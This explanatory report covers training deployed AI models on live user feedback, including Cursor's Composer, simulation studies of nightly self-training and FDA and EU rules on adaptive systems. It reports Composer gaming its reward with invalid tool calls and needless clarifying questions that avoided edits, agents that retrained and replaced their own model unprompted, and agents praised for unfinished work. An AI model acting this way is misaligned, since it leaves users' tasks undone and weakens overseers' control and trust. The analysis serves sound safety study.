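Elon Musk's xAI described its chatbot Grok 4.20, which appeared in February 2026, in terms closer to Cursor's claim. Basenor's *Grok 4.20 Is Live* describes weekly updates based on real-world use and quotes Musk as saying that "major upgrades are still landing every week." AIgazine lists four phases: deploy, collect, learn and validate, with A/B tests before each release. Neither account gives results like Cursor's or explains what users' feedback changed, so the weekly upgrades may have been largely ordinary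 engineering.

SpaceX, which has absorbed Musk's AI business, now owns both Grok and Cursor, which it bought for $60 billion, according to The Information's *Inside Musk’s First Address to Cursor*. *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that Cursor had been renamed Grok Build by the end of November 2026. Grok 4.5, the first Grok model trained alongside Cursor, still came out as a conventional named release in July, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Cursor continues to advertise that it releases improved versions of Composer several times a day.

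### Two ways Composer gamed its reward

Live training also taught Composer two ways to raise its reward without doing better work. Both exploited cases in which failure cost nothing.

The first involved tool calls, the structured commands an agent uses to open files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any example that contained an invalid call, presumably because it looked useless as data. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. A failed attempt with valid calls earned a negative reward, which made it less likely, but one with an invalid call was discarded and so went unpenalized. Over many updates, invalid calls could therefore replace ordinary failures. Jackson and colleagues fixed this by keeping the examples with invalid calls and counting them as bad. They don't say how they discovered the problem.

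The second involved Composer asking questions to avoid risky edits. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made, and it could not lose reward for code it had not written, so it learned to ask the user a clarifying question when an edit was risky. Some of this is welcome, since an agent should ask when a request is ambiguous. But because of a quirk in the reward, the incentive to ask never reversed, and the share of responses with edits began to fall steeply. Staff monitoring that share noticed the decline and changed the reward until the share stabilised.

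Tab's reward also gives 0 for showing nothing, but this does no harm because a programmer who is typing has not asked for anything, and the model still earns more by showing a good suggestion. Someone who asks Composer to fix a bug wants an edit, so a reward that lets the model avoid a penalty by not editing encourages it to leave the bug unfixed.

Composer exploited only the way Cursor turned its behaviour into training data. Agents with wider access can alter a model directly. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (2026) describes experiments in which coding agents given routine maintenance work sometimes retrained and replaced the model they ran on, without being told to.

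### Whether a hack works as a bug report

Jackson and colleagues concede that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training, because the model can exploit every part of the system, from data collection to the reward formula. But they argue that it is also harder to get away with, because real users have work to finish and don't put up with cheating that would earn a higher score in a simulation. If the reward truly captures what users want, a model that raises it must be getting better, so each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report" about the training system.

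The argument assumes that the reward captures what users want, but a hack is possible only where it doesn't. Users' reactions did not correct either of Composer's hacks. People who got a broken tool call may well have been annoyed, but Cursor was discarding those examples, so their annoyance could not affect the reward. People who got needless questions could complain, but the reward kept favouring questions. Cursor learned of this second hack from a graph of how often Composer edited code, which someone at the company had decided to monitor.

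A weaker version of the argument holds up. Live use gives a developer many measurements besides the reward, and a reward hack that makes the product worse will often show up in one of them, provided that users notice the failure and respond to it, and the developer records the response. Coding meets these conditions unusually often, because code that doesn't run is obvious within minutes and the person who asked for it can usually judge it.

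Some coding faults earn the model a good score and no bug report. Code can work and still contain a security hole. If the user keeps it, the system records a success, and the hole may not be found until months later, if ever. An agent that talks a programmer out of a difficult but necessary change will also score well on both of Cursor's measures of satisfaction. The model in Williams and colleagues' simulation behaved similarly when it talked customers out of trips it couldn't book.

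### When reports arrive late

Many faults lie between these extremes. Users do notice them, but only after a while, when a test fails or a colleague reviews the code. A simple model, offered here as an illustration and not as a description of Composer, shows how such a delay limits the pace of correction. Let the error be the amount by which the model asks too many clarifying questions, on some scale, so that a negative error means too few. Each update removes a fraction k of the error that users experienced d updates ago:

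next error = current error − k × (error d updates ago)

The error dies away only if k is above 0 and below a limit (with the angle in radians):

limit on k = 2 sin(π / (2(2d + 1)))

This gives 2 for d = 0, 1 for d = 1 and 0.62 for d = 2. The table shows what happens when k is 0.8 and the error had been 1 for some time before the first update:

| Updates so far | d = 0 | d = 1 | d = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
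| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.04 | −0.60 | −0.60 |
| 3 | 0.01 | −0.76 | −1.40 |
| 4 | 0.00 | −0.28 | −1.56 |
| 8 | 0.00 | −0.15 | 2.15 |
| 12 | 0.00 | 0.25 | −2.33 |

With no delay, the fault is nearly gone after three updates. With a delay of one update, the model overshoots, swings back and slowly settles. With a delay of two, it never settles. After the second update the model already asks too few questions, but the reports still date from when it asked too many, so the third update makes things worse. Then the complaints about too few questions arrive, and the developer overcorrects in the other direction. Users want the same thing throughout, and the instability comes entirely from the delay in their reports, whereas in Perdomo and colleagues' analysis retraining could diverge because the model changed what users wanted.

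If a fault does harm that becomes visible after a week, updating every five hours makes d about 34 and limits k to about 0.045 per update. Over the week's 34 or so updates, the fractions can add up to at most roughly 1.5. A developer who updates once a week has d = 1 and a limit of 1 per week, so updating 34 times as often raises the maximum pace by only about half. Even continuous updating would raise it only to π/2, or about 1.57 per week, because the harm would still take a week to become visible.

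Fast updates do no damage in this model if k, the strength of each correction, is small enough. But a developer may choose k by watching the faults that show up at once. With k = 0.2 and updates every five hours, a fault that users report immediately shrinks to about a tenth of its size in just over two days, so the setting appears to work well. For a fault that takes a week to appear, however, 0.2 is more than four times the limit, and correcting it at that strength would produce ever larger swings. A developer could avoid this by giving late signals less weight in each update or by handling them in a separate, slower cycle.

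The model also assumes that users' reports, however late, are right on average. If the reports are biased so that they always show the error as 0.3 higher than it is, updates stop changing the coding model only when its true error is −0.3, whatever the values of k and d. Faster correction only brings it to that error sooner. With k = 0.2 and no delay, the coding model covers half the distance in about three updates, which take 15 hours on Cursor's cycle and three weeks on a weekly one.

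Copilot's developers had to deal with a bias of this kind. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that they originally optimised the model for the highest possible acceptance rate, but later realised that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions, which are easy to accept and save little work. After users complained, they added other goals, including the number of characters that users accept and keep, and the new model raised that number by 20 percent. The improvement came from the better measure, whereas more frequent updates based on acceptance rate alone would have shifted the model towards short suggestions faster.

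### Longer tasks and smaller groups of users

Composer gets feedback quickly because most jobs are still short and users respond within an hour of an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work in the background for longer, with users returning every few hours or less often. There will be fewer reactions, but each should be clearer because users will be judging finished work rather than individual edits.

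Users are less likely to misjudge a finished program than a fragment, so waiting for clearer reactions would reduce the bias, but the feedback would arrive later. If a job takes ten hours and Cursor updates every five, the version that began the job will be two updates out of date when the user sees the result. Data from that job would no longer be on-policy, and in the delay model the limit on k would fall from 2 to 0.62. Cassano told Sequoia Capital that his team was still shortening the interval between updates to make training more stable while it worked out the right settings, but would have to lengthen it again as tasks grew.

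Long tasks also make it harder to assign credit. The model gets something like a single thumbs-up or thumbs-down at the end of a job, which doesn't identify which of its many steps caused the result. Cursor advertises Composer 2.5 for jobs with hundreds of tool calls. If one bad decision near the beginning ruined such a job, a simple training method would also penalize the hundreds of sensible steps that followed, and separating them from the bad decision would require averaging over a great many jobs.

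Cursor is also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations or kinds of work. This would keep one company's habits out of everybody else's model.

The obstacle is the amount of data needed. Each cycle uses billions of tokens because individual reactions are noisy. Suppose an organisation accounts for a thousandth of Composer's use and needs as much data for an update as the general model does. If collecting that data takes most of the present five-hour cycle, the organisation would wait nearly seven months for an update. It could update sooner by learning from fewer reactions, but a few enthusiastic or careless programmers would then have much more influence over what the model learned. A team that routinely keeps insecure code would get a model that writes more of it, because there would be no reactions from other users to counteract the team's.

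## What happens over weeks and months of updates, 2026

Cursor updates a model every five hours, or nearly 150 times a month, but its published tests don't show how a model changes over a long series of updates. Kongsilp followed much smaller models through up to a year of nightly updates. Most improved within days, and many then lost everything they had gained. Other researchers report lasting gains from real conversations, purchases and code, but over far fewer updates.

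### Learning at night from the day's work

Kongsilp ran 127 simulations of agents that attempted 30 tasks a day for simulated users. Each night, the agents trained on the attempts a judge had accepted as lessons and repeated recent lessons. This training changed only an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to a fixed model. The agents were versions of the language model Qwen3 with 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters, small enough for a laptop.

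Most runs took place in WebShop, a simulated online shop. The agent reads a request, searches and buys something, and the shop scores how well the purchase matches the request. An attempt ends with a purchase or after 15 steps. Regular tests on 50 separate tasks measured progress on a scale from 0 to 100.

The first experiment compared ways of choosing the lessons, with five runs of each (one crashed). All the agents began at about 13.

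| What decided which attempts became lessons | Average exam score on day 14 |
|---|---|
| The shop's own score (the true outcome) | 63 |
| The user's stated verdict, read without error | 42 |
| The agent, without hearing the user | 27 |
| The agent, after hearing the user | 23 |
| Nothing (no training) | 14 |

The agents that judged themselves seemed successful at first, but by day 14 every one of them scored lower than it had on day 7. After the first week, they averaged 55 without the user's words and 45 with them, compared with 62 for the agents that learned from the true outcome.

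Kongsilp then let five agents continue for a year, judging themselves after hearing the user. They peaked at 52 around day 6, were back near their starting level by day 14 and ended the year at 5, with three of the five at zero. The one agent that learned from the true outcome finished the year at 61, so a long series of updates is not harmful in itself. Three adapter designs meant to protect earlier learning didn't stop the decline.

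The agents learned a very simple skill, pressing the "Buy Now" button. Before training, they bought something in only 19 percent of exam tasks and usually ran out of steps. After two weeks of learning from the true outcome, they bought something in 99 percent, but their purchases matched the requests no better than before. The agents that collapsed had stopped pressing the button. Agents might learn and lose a subtler skill more slowly.

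The comparison also has a flaw that may explain some of the difference between the judges. With every judge except the true outcome, the agent got a second try after an attempt judged bad, and extra training on the result.

### Telling thanks from approval

In later experiments, a separate classifier used the user's reaction to judge whether the attempt had succeeded. It was not given the agent's work, and its weights stayed fixed, so the agent could not change how its attempts were judged. The first version worked fairly well with a simulated user who reacted plainly, such as by saying "perfect" after a perfect purchase. Its agents averaged 40 on day 14, after learning from at most seven lessons each.

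Kongsilp then made the user more lifelike. When the agent had bought nothing, the user gave up half the time, sometimes thanking it warmly for the effort. A second version of the classifier, trained on labels from a 32-billion-parameter model, often mistook these thanks for approval, as the first version had. In three of five runs, it accepted one to three of these failures on the first night. The agents in those runs scored 3 or less the next day and never recovered. The agents in the other two runs reached 55 and 57.

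A larger classifier might not have done better. The 32-billion-parameter model classified about half of the politely unhappy messages as approval, even though it had generated them.

The third version first checked whether the reaction was a clear verdict on the result, and scored it only if it was. On recorded reactions, it mistook users giving up or complaining politely for success 1.0 percent of the time, compared with 15.8 percent for the second version. This comparison is biased towards the third version, because its instructions included an example almost identical to one of the cases where a user gave up. The third version also recognised fewer real acceptances, 59 percent compared with 70 percent for the second.

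Four of its five runs scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, close to the 63 of the agents trained on true outcomes. The fifth collapsed after learning from a single case of giving up on the first night. The other four then fell to between 9 and 22 by day 60. At most a tenth of their lessons were failures, so wrong lessons don't easily explain the decline.

The agents' gains may have faded because they had too few lessons, about two a day compared with 20 for agents trained on true outcomes. But agents in an earlier experiment kept their gains to day 14 with even fewer. Kongsilp proposes limiting an agent trained on true outcomes to two lessons a day to test whether too few lessons alone can cause the fading.

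### Customers who could not see the result

The shoppers knew what the agent had bought, but customers in τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark, can't see the database where the agent works. This makes them as easy to mislead as the simulated travellers who believed false booking claims.

Kongsilp ran agents of both sizes there for 30 days with the strict classifier, three times for each size. In about 80 percent of the conversations the classifier accepted as lessons, the agent had failed and the customer had thanked it anyway. One customer wanted to cancel all their upcoming flights. The agent didn't cancel them, but the customer said that was all they needed and thanked it. The classifier had classified the customer's words correctly, so a better reading of them could not have caught the failure.

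The larger agents' success rate on the exams fell from 23 to 4 percent. The smaller agents' rate fell less, from 21 to 15 percent. Kongsilp suggests this is because they learned from few conversations, but that explanation is doubtful, since they accepted 212 conversations and the larger agents accepted only slightly more, 232. On retail tasks, the smaller agents' success rate could not fall much because it started at only 5 percent.

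Even when the larger agents learned only from real successes, they got worse at some tasks. They improved on airline tasks, from 28 to 35 percent, but fell from 32 to 10 percent on telecom tasks, which they never practised. Nearly three quarters of their lessons came from airline tasks, where they succeeded most often. This is only a hint, because there were just three runs and the tests were small, but it suggests that a model learning from its successes may specialise in what it already does well.

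### How wrong lessons compound

When a model's own work supplies its training data, a constant rate of misjudgement doesn't produce a constant share of wrong lessons. Before any learning in τ²-bench, the strict classifier accepted 50 percent of successful retail conversations and 6 percent of failed ones. If an agent succeeds at a fraction s of its tasks, those rates give:

share of failures among lessons = 0.06 × (1 − s) / (0.5 × s + 0.06 × (1 − s))

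When the agent succeeds 60 percent of the time, failures make up 7 percent of the lessons. When it succeeds 10 percent of the time, they make up 52 percent, because the classifier is just as accurate but has more failures to misclassify.

Suppose the agent has already learned all it can from correct lessons, and each night its success rate falls by a percentage equal to the share of its lessons that are wrong. If 10 percent are wrong, a success rate of 50 percent falls to 45. This rule is invented, but it shows how each decline in the agent's success rate speeds up the next. The last column shows what would happen if the share of wrong lessons stayed at 7 percent, as it might if a different, unchanging model supplied the data.

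| Nights of training | Success rate | Failures among the next lessons | Success rate with a constant 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 7% | 60% |
| 2 | 51% | 10% | 51% |
| 4 | 40% | 15% | 44% |
| 6 | 27% | 24% | 38% |
| 8 | 14% | 42% | 32% |
| 10 | 3% | 77% | 28% |

For the first two nights the columns are the same, so an early test would not reveal the difference.

In practice, correct lessons can also repair damage. Suppose each one helps in proportion to the tasks the agent still gets wrong, and each wrong one hurts in proportion to the tasks it gets right. The success rate then cancels out of the comparison, and the agent improves only if:

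(share of successes accepted) / (share of failures accepted) > (harm of one wrong lesson) / (benefit of one correct lesson)

For retail customers, the left side is 50/6, or about 8, so the classifier can help unless a wrong lesson does more than about eight times as much harm as a correct one does good. For airline customers, the classifier accepted 6 percent of successes and 30 percent of failures, so the left side is 0.2. The agent then gets worse unless a correct lesson does at least five times as much good as a wrong one does harm.

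Wrong lessons had a strong effect in the shop partly because the early experiments counted each step of a lesson as a separate training example. A failed attempt that ran to the 15-step limit therefore carried five times the weight of a three-step purchase. When Kongsilp gave every lesson equal weight and delayed training until an agent had five of them, two of five runs collapsed instead of three. A collapsed agent also produced hardly any successes to replace the bad lessons, so it kept repeating them every night.

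Across 97 two-week shopping runs, agents with a larger share of failures among their lessons tended to finish with lower scores. The rank correlation was −0.81, where −1 would mean that a larger share always went with a lower score. Kongsilp points out that this is partly circular, because a collapsed agent has only failures to learn from. In the runs where agents judged themselves, failures made up between 17 and 47 percent of lessons, and their share predicted the final score only weakly.

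The first night is better evidence because all the agents start at about the same level. In 20 runs that used a classifier, seven agents learned from a failure on the first night, and six of those ended with a score of 3 or less. Of the other 13, 12 ended with a score of at least 28, and the one that ended lower never learned anything. An agent had at most six lessons that night, so a single failure could be most of its training.

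### Gains from follow-up messages

Several groups have nonetheless improved models by training them on what users said. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* describes a method that needs neither a rating nor a separate judge. The model looks again at its own answer with the user's next message in view, and training compares the probability of each word before and after:

signal = log(probability with the follow-up / probability without it)

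Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, the model answers "Yes, water is wet," and the user complains about the extra words. With the complaint in its context, the model might give those words a probability of 0.1 instead of 0.8. The training signal is log(0.1/0.8), or about −2.1, which makes the words less likely in future. If the user changes the subject instead, the probabilities barely move and the model learns almost nothing.

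The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 real conversations in which users had often expressed dissatisfaction or asked for changes. Its score on an instruction-following test rose from 83.9 to 85.0 percent, and its win rate in comparisons of open-ended answers rose from 49.3 to 51.9 percent. Training on randomly chosen conversations produced smaller gains and slightly reduced performance on difficult maths and coding questions. Qwen3-4B gained more on the open-ended answers, but its performance on the difficult questions also fell, perhaps because a smaller model is worse at interpreting what a complaint implies.

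Some justified complaints should not change the model for everyone. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) divides each message into parts and sorts them into three groups. The first group is corrections of factual errors, which apply to everyone who asks the same question, so training builds them into the model's normal answers. The second is refinements that suit only some situations, such as a request for a kitchen analogy, so a second adapter learns when they are needed. The third is unrelated requests, such as one for a poem, which contain no information about the model's earlier answer.

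In data from real users, only about a fifth of the parts were corrections of the first kind. On a benchmark with simulated feedback, this method raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 49.2 to 55.9, while training on whole follow-up messages raised it to 49.6. For a second model, Ministral3-14B, treating corrections and refinements alike reduced the 3.4-point gain by about two points.

The gains on real users' questions were smaller. Ministral's win rate against the answers in the original conversations rose by about one percentage point. Li and colleagues found fully usable feedback in 97.0 percent of the simulated tasks but only 50.4 percent of the real ones, so experiments with simulated users probably overstate how much a company could learn from its customers.

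### Whether users' complaints are too noisy

At the 2025 EMNLP conference, Liu and colleagues were more sceptical about feedback as a training signal. More than half of users' later messages in long conversations contained feedback, but GPT-4o-mini found only 36 percent of the messages that people had marked as containing it. Praise was also a poor guide, because some users praised a model for answering harmful requests to encourage it to continue. Training on praise could therefore weaken a model's safety behaviour.

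Complaints were also less useful than the researchers had hoped. They had a stronger model rewrite answers that users had complained about, once with the complaint and once from scratch. In one of their two collections of conversations, an automatic scorer preferred the version written with the complaint only 19 percent of the time. When the scorer could also read the complaint, the figure rose to 48 percent.

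Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that automatic scoring is largely at fault. They gave models real answers that users had criticised and measured how often the models' rewrites fixed the problem. Including the user's criticism raised the success rate from 70 to 89 percent for a large model and from 26 to 53 percent for a small one. In cases where only the rewrite made with feedback fixed the problem, a strong judge model preferred that rewrite just 34 percent of the time for the large model and 54 percent for the small one.

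A model that can't find an error without help may also fail to recognise the correction. If so, a release gate that relies on a judge model could reject an update that fixes real faults, or show no benefit from it. But the figures for real conversations are uncertain, because another model decided whether each problem was fixed, and its verdicts agreed only weakly with a human annotator's. In a cleaner test, the researchers planted the errors, and the deciding model's verdicts agreed closely with the annotator's. Feedback again helped both models fix more errors.

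Don-Yehiya and colleagues also excluded praise and anything that reflected one person's taste, which removed about half of the remaining complaints. They tested whether a model could repair a single answer when shown the complaint, and didn't train any weights. Their results therefore show that complaints contain useful information, which is compatible with Liu and colleagues' finding that training on them gives mixed results.

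### Purchases and finished code

In *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on customers' purchases and comments, using logs from a shopping assistant on the Chinese retail site JD.com. They first used about 6,300 sessions that ended in a purchase, rewarding the model for ranking the purchased item near the top. They then used about 7,400 conversational turns in which customers had criticised a recommendation, rejected it or added a requirement. They discarded turns where the customer changed the subject or abandoned the task, because these revealed little about the recommendation.

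The model put the purchased item first in 42 percent of test sessions, up from 27 percent. Its new answers dealt with the customer's objection about 60 percent of the time, up from 55 percent, according to a judge model. The first result is more convincing because it depends on what the customer bought. But the test used logged sessions, so it doesn't show whether customers would have bought more from the new model.

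One of the paper's examples shows the weakness of the second measure. A customer wanted only clothes that could arrive that day. An earlier reply had listed sets from two brands as arriving the next day. The trained model recommended sets from the same two brands and said they came with 30-minute delivery. The judge counted the problem as solved, but the example includes no evidence that the clothes would arrive in time.

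In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) at Tencent trained a code-completion model on the code programmers eventually left in place, whether or not they had accepted a suggestion. Another model cut each example down to the next useful piece, and a verifier removed errors, passwords and malicious code. Over five months, the share of suggestions programmers accepted rose from 25.7 to 35.7 percent. Among users outside the company, it rose from 25.0 to 37.6 percent.

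This is strong evidence that users' corrections can improve a model, but weaker evidence that a model can safely keep learning from its own work. The team spent those months improving how it selected and cleaned the data, and its main training used a fixed set of 50,000 examples. Programmers' finished code also supplied the right answer, whereas a shopper who thanked the agent could only approve what it had already done.

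### Why some models improved and others decayed

The studies differ in several ways at once:

| Training signal | Could someone check the result? | Rounds of updating | Parameters | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up messages | Often | 1 | 4–8 billion | Small gains, a few losses |
| Sorted feedback | Often | 1–2 | 8–14 billion | Gains |
| JD.com purchases and complaints | Mostly | 1 | 4–8 billion | Gains |
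| Tencent programmers' code | Yes | Not stated | 7 billion | Gains |
| Puzzle games | Yes | About 3 | 1.7–8 billion | Gains |
| Kongsilp's shoppers | Yes | 14–365 | 0.6 billion | Depended on the judge |
| Kongsilp's service customers | No | 30 | 0.6–1.7 billion | Decline |

The number of rounds is probably the most important difference. If Kongsilp had stopped after a week, the agents that judged themselves would have looked like a success, with scores three or four times as high as at the start. Studies that stop after one or two rounds can't rule out a similar decline later. Most of them couldn't have produced one anyway, because they trained on existing logs. For example, the conversations used for learning from follow-up messages contained answers from older OpenAI models, so the newly trained model's mistakes could not enter its later training data. Li and colleagues did collect new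 feedback on their updated model and saw further gains when they trained it again, but they stopped after that round.

Repeated updating worked when feedback on the result was reliable. Dong and colleagues' puzzle-playing models got accurate feedback from the games and kept improving for a few rounds. The Kongsilp agent that learned from the true outcome for a year also had accurate feedback.

A larger model may also be better at judging its own work and interpreting complaints. None of the studies followed a model of 8 billion parameters or more through weeks of updates, so the effect of size over that period hasn't been tested directly. But size can't supply information that the user never had, and in the customer-service runs the larger agents declined further than the smaller ones.

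Careful filtering helped in nearly every study, but it needs a lot of data. A personal agent that handles 30 tasks a day may be left with two examples after filtering. Tencent's service handled about 2.7 million completion requests a day, so a filter that kept one in a thousand would still leave about 2,700. Large services can therefore ignore doubtful reactions and still have enough data, while a model that learns from one person may have to learn from few examples or accept bad ones.

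Kongsilp suggests learning from what users do later as well as from what they say. A customer who thanks an agent for the wrong jacket may still return it. Politeness doesn't affect such actions, and they can expose failures that the user couldn't see at the time. But they may come days or weeks after the agent has learned from the thanks.

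## Rules for systems that keep learning after approval, 2019–2026

Cursor can replace a coding model every five hours without anyone's permission, but the maker of an AI system that reads medical scans must normally submit a new application to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a significant change, because the FDA authorises a particular version of a device. American and European rules now both allow the maker to describe future changes in advance, so that the original approval covers them. Neither set of rules applies to an ordinary chatbot, but a developer could follow the same procedure voluntarily and still release corrections within a day or two.

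### Locked and adaptive algorithms

In April 2019, the FDA published a discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, that distinguished two kinds of algorithm. A locked algorithm always gives the same result for the same input. An adaptive algorithm changes its behaviour through a defined learning process, so the same scan might get a different result next month. The AI devices the FDA had authorised by then were typically locked.

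The paper also distinguishes learning from updating. An algorithm learns when it works out from new cases how to change, but it updates only when the new version goes into use. A device could therefore learn every day but update only once a year, and a regulator who wants to protect patients can concentrate on the updates.

The definition of "locked" suits software that reads scans better than it suits chatbots. Most chatbots choose their words partly at random, so one with fixed weights can answer the same question differently each time. Strictly, such a chatbot would not count as locked, even though it doesn't learn from its users. Anyone comparing two versions of a chatbot needs many answers to tell a real change from this random variation.

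### What a change control plan contains

FDA's solution is the predetermined change control plan. The agency accepted the first ones as early as 2020, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), and Congress wrote them into law in December 2022. The current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from August 2025 and asks for three documents. The December 2024 version of FDA's guidance, which it replaced, describes them in detail:

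1. **Description of modifications.** The maker lists the specific changes it intends to make and how often. It also states whether people or software will carry them out, and whether every hospital will get the same version.
2. **Modification protocol.** For each change, the maker sets out how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release it. It fixes the pass marks in advance and keeps the test data away from the developers. If an update fails because of the change itself, the maker records the failure and does not release it.
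3. **Impact assessment.** The maker weighs the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together.

The last requirement addresses what went wrong with GPT-4o in April 2025, when OpenAI combined several changes that had each looked beneficial by themselves.

The maker submits the plan with its application for the device. Once FDA has authorised both, the maker can release any change that follows the plan without applying again. A significant change that departs from the plan generally makes the device illegal to sell, and FDA can seize it or go to court. OpenAI and Cursor, by contrast, choose their own release tests and can drop any of them at any time.

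In a January 2025 webinar on the guidance, FDA staff gave the example of an imaging system that highlights possible cancers. Its plan lets the maker retrain it to work faster, as long as it still catches enough cancers and doesn't raise too many false alarms. The maker may release a version that is 20 percent faster and equally accurate. If the maker also wants doctors to use a different dose of the accompanying imaging drug, it has to apply again, because the plan didn't mention the dose.

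Fibresolve, a device that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease, has been through such an update. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the retrained version had to meet the same accuracy targets as the original and do no worse than the previous version for particular groups of patients. No patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets.

A plan can't turn a device into a different one. The 2019 paper gives the example of software that uses skin images to help manage healing scars. Its maker could not use a plan to extend it to diagnosing melanoma, where a mistake could kill someone.

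### Few plans, and perhaps no continuous learning

Most AI devices authorised by FDA don't have a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that researchers led by Patryk Dabek found plans in 43 of the 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4 percent. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found them in 28 of 168 devices from 2024, or 16.7 percent. That study probably covered only part of the year's devices, because *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* counts 977 authorisations between January 2023 and June 2026, an average of 279 a year.

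A device with a plan does not have to learn continuously. Fibresolve is locked between updates, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that most authorised devices use fixed algorithms. The guidance allows plans in which software makes the changes automatically, but FDA suggests that makers set clear limits on such updates and discuss them with the agency first. It is unclear whether any authorised device updates automatically.

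FDA has not settled what those limits should be for language models. In *FDA Perspective*, a November 2025 presentation on mental health devices, Guerrieri listed this as an open question, along with how to tell users that a device has changed automatically. In August 2026 the agency published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that proposes no policy. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) quotes the FDA paper's suggestion that the agency might accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for more monitoring afterwards. The comment period closed on 19 October, and Covington thinks formal policy could still be months or years away.

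### The EU's rules on feedback loops

*The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) points out that European approval was also designed for systems that stay the same. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has two provisions for high-risk systems that continue to learn. High-risk systems include most medical AI and systems such as those that screen job applicants or judge whether someone can repay a loan.

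Article 15(4) deals with feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence the data it later receives. For example, recruiters mostly interview the applicants a hiring system ranks highly, so a system that learns from their choices may treat its early mistakes as correct. The Act requires developers to eliminate this risk or reduce it as far as possible, and to take suitable measures against any remaining loops, but it doesn't set a numerical limit or prescribe a test.

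Before selling a high-risk system, the provider (the company that puts it on the market) must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. Under Article 43(4), a substantial modification normally requires a new assessment. But a change to a system that continues to learn doesn't count as substantial if the provider had already determined it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation.

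The AI Act, much like FDA, lets companies describe future changes in advance. FDA reviews every plan before it takes effect, but under the AI Act, providers carry out the assessment themselves for most high-risk uses outside regulated products. A company could therefore describe its future changes very broadly without any outsider's approval.

As adopted, the Act applied these duties to the high-risk uses it lists, such as hiring, from August 2026, and to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to no later than December 2027 and August 2028, respectively.

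Neither article covers a general-purpose chatbot unless its provider intends it for a high-risk use. Developers of general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025, mainly to document their models. Those with the most capable models must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. These duties may lead a developer to examine how it trains on users' ratings, but they don't include a specific rule on feedback loops or require a list of changes agreed in advance. A company could therefore retrain a chatbot on users' ratings every night without the kind of plan that a device maker needs to retrain software that reads medical scans.

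### A customer-service model updated every night

Suppose an online shop has a chatbot that looks up orders, answers questions and issues small refunds. Each night the shop trains it on the day's ratings. The shop decides to write a plan for the chatbot, even though it is neither a medical device nor a high-risk system.

The plan could allow training to change how the chatbot words its answers, which help pages it consults, when it asks a clarifying question and how soon it passes a customer to staff. It would rule out changes to the refund limit, the identity checks and what the chatbot tells customers about their legal rights, as well as new tasks. If the chatbot began to decide which customers could buy on credit, for example, it would probably become a high-risk system under the AI Act.

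The shop can enforce some of these limits without testing by keeping the refund limit and identity checks in ordinary program code that training can't alter. In December 2025, the FDA cleared UpDoc, a device with a similar structure. Innolitics describes it as a conversational interface around a fixed medical protocol.

To satisfy Article 15(4), the shop would also need data that its own updates had not influenced. It could keep a small, random group of customers on the original chatbot and have staff read a random sample of all conversations, both rated and unrated. Otherwise it would learn nothing from customers who gave up without leaving a rating, and might assume they were satisfied.

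The shop then has to decide how many test tasks it needs. Suppose it will tolerate a fall of less than 2 percentage points in the share of tasks the chatbot completes. It wants an update that is really 2 points worse to have only a 5 percent chance of passing, and one that is no worse to have a 90 percent chance. If both versions attempt the same tasks, then approximately:

tasks needed = 8.6 × (share of tasks that only one version completes) / (tolerated fall)²

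Successive versions behave much alike. If one succeeds and the other fails on 5 percent of tasks, the shop needs 8.6 × 0.05 / 0.02², or about 1,100 tasks, to compare them. After months of updates, the current version may differ from the original on 20 percent of tasks, and comparing those two takes about 4,300. The guidance calls for device makers to do both comparisons, so the shop uses 4,300 new tasks each night.

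| Nightly test | Condition for release | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 4,300 simulated service tasks, checked against the order database | Less than 2 points worse than yesterday's version and than the original | 90 minutes |
| 500 attempts to get round the refund and identity rules | No new kind of violation | 10 minutes |
| 500 tasks in which a tool fails | Admits the failure at least as often as the original | 10 minutes |
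| 60 changed answers, read by three staff | No serious error | 60 minutes |

The times assume that each simulated conversation takes two minutes, that 300 run at once and that all three versions attempt every task. The test in which tools fail is included because models in both Williams and colleagues' simulation and Kongsilp's customer-service runs received approval for work they had not done.

The tests take just under three hours. If training ends at 2 a.m. on Tuesday, the automated tests finish before 4 a.m., and staff can read the changed answers between 9 and 10 a.m. The shop then gives the new version to 5 percent of customers for a day. A fault that customers rate down on Monday would be corrected for everyone by 10 a.m. on Wednesday, 32 hours later than if the shop had released the update straight after training.

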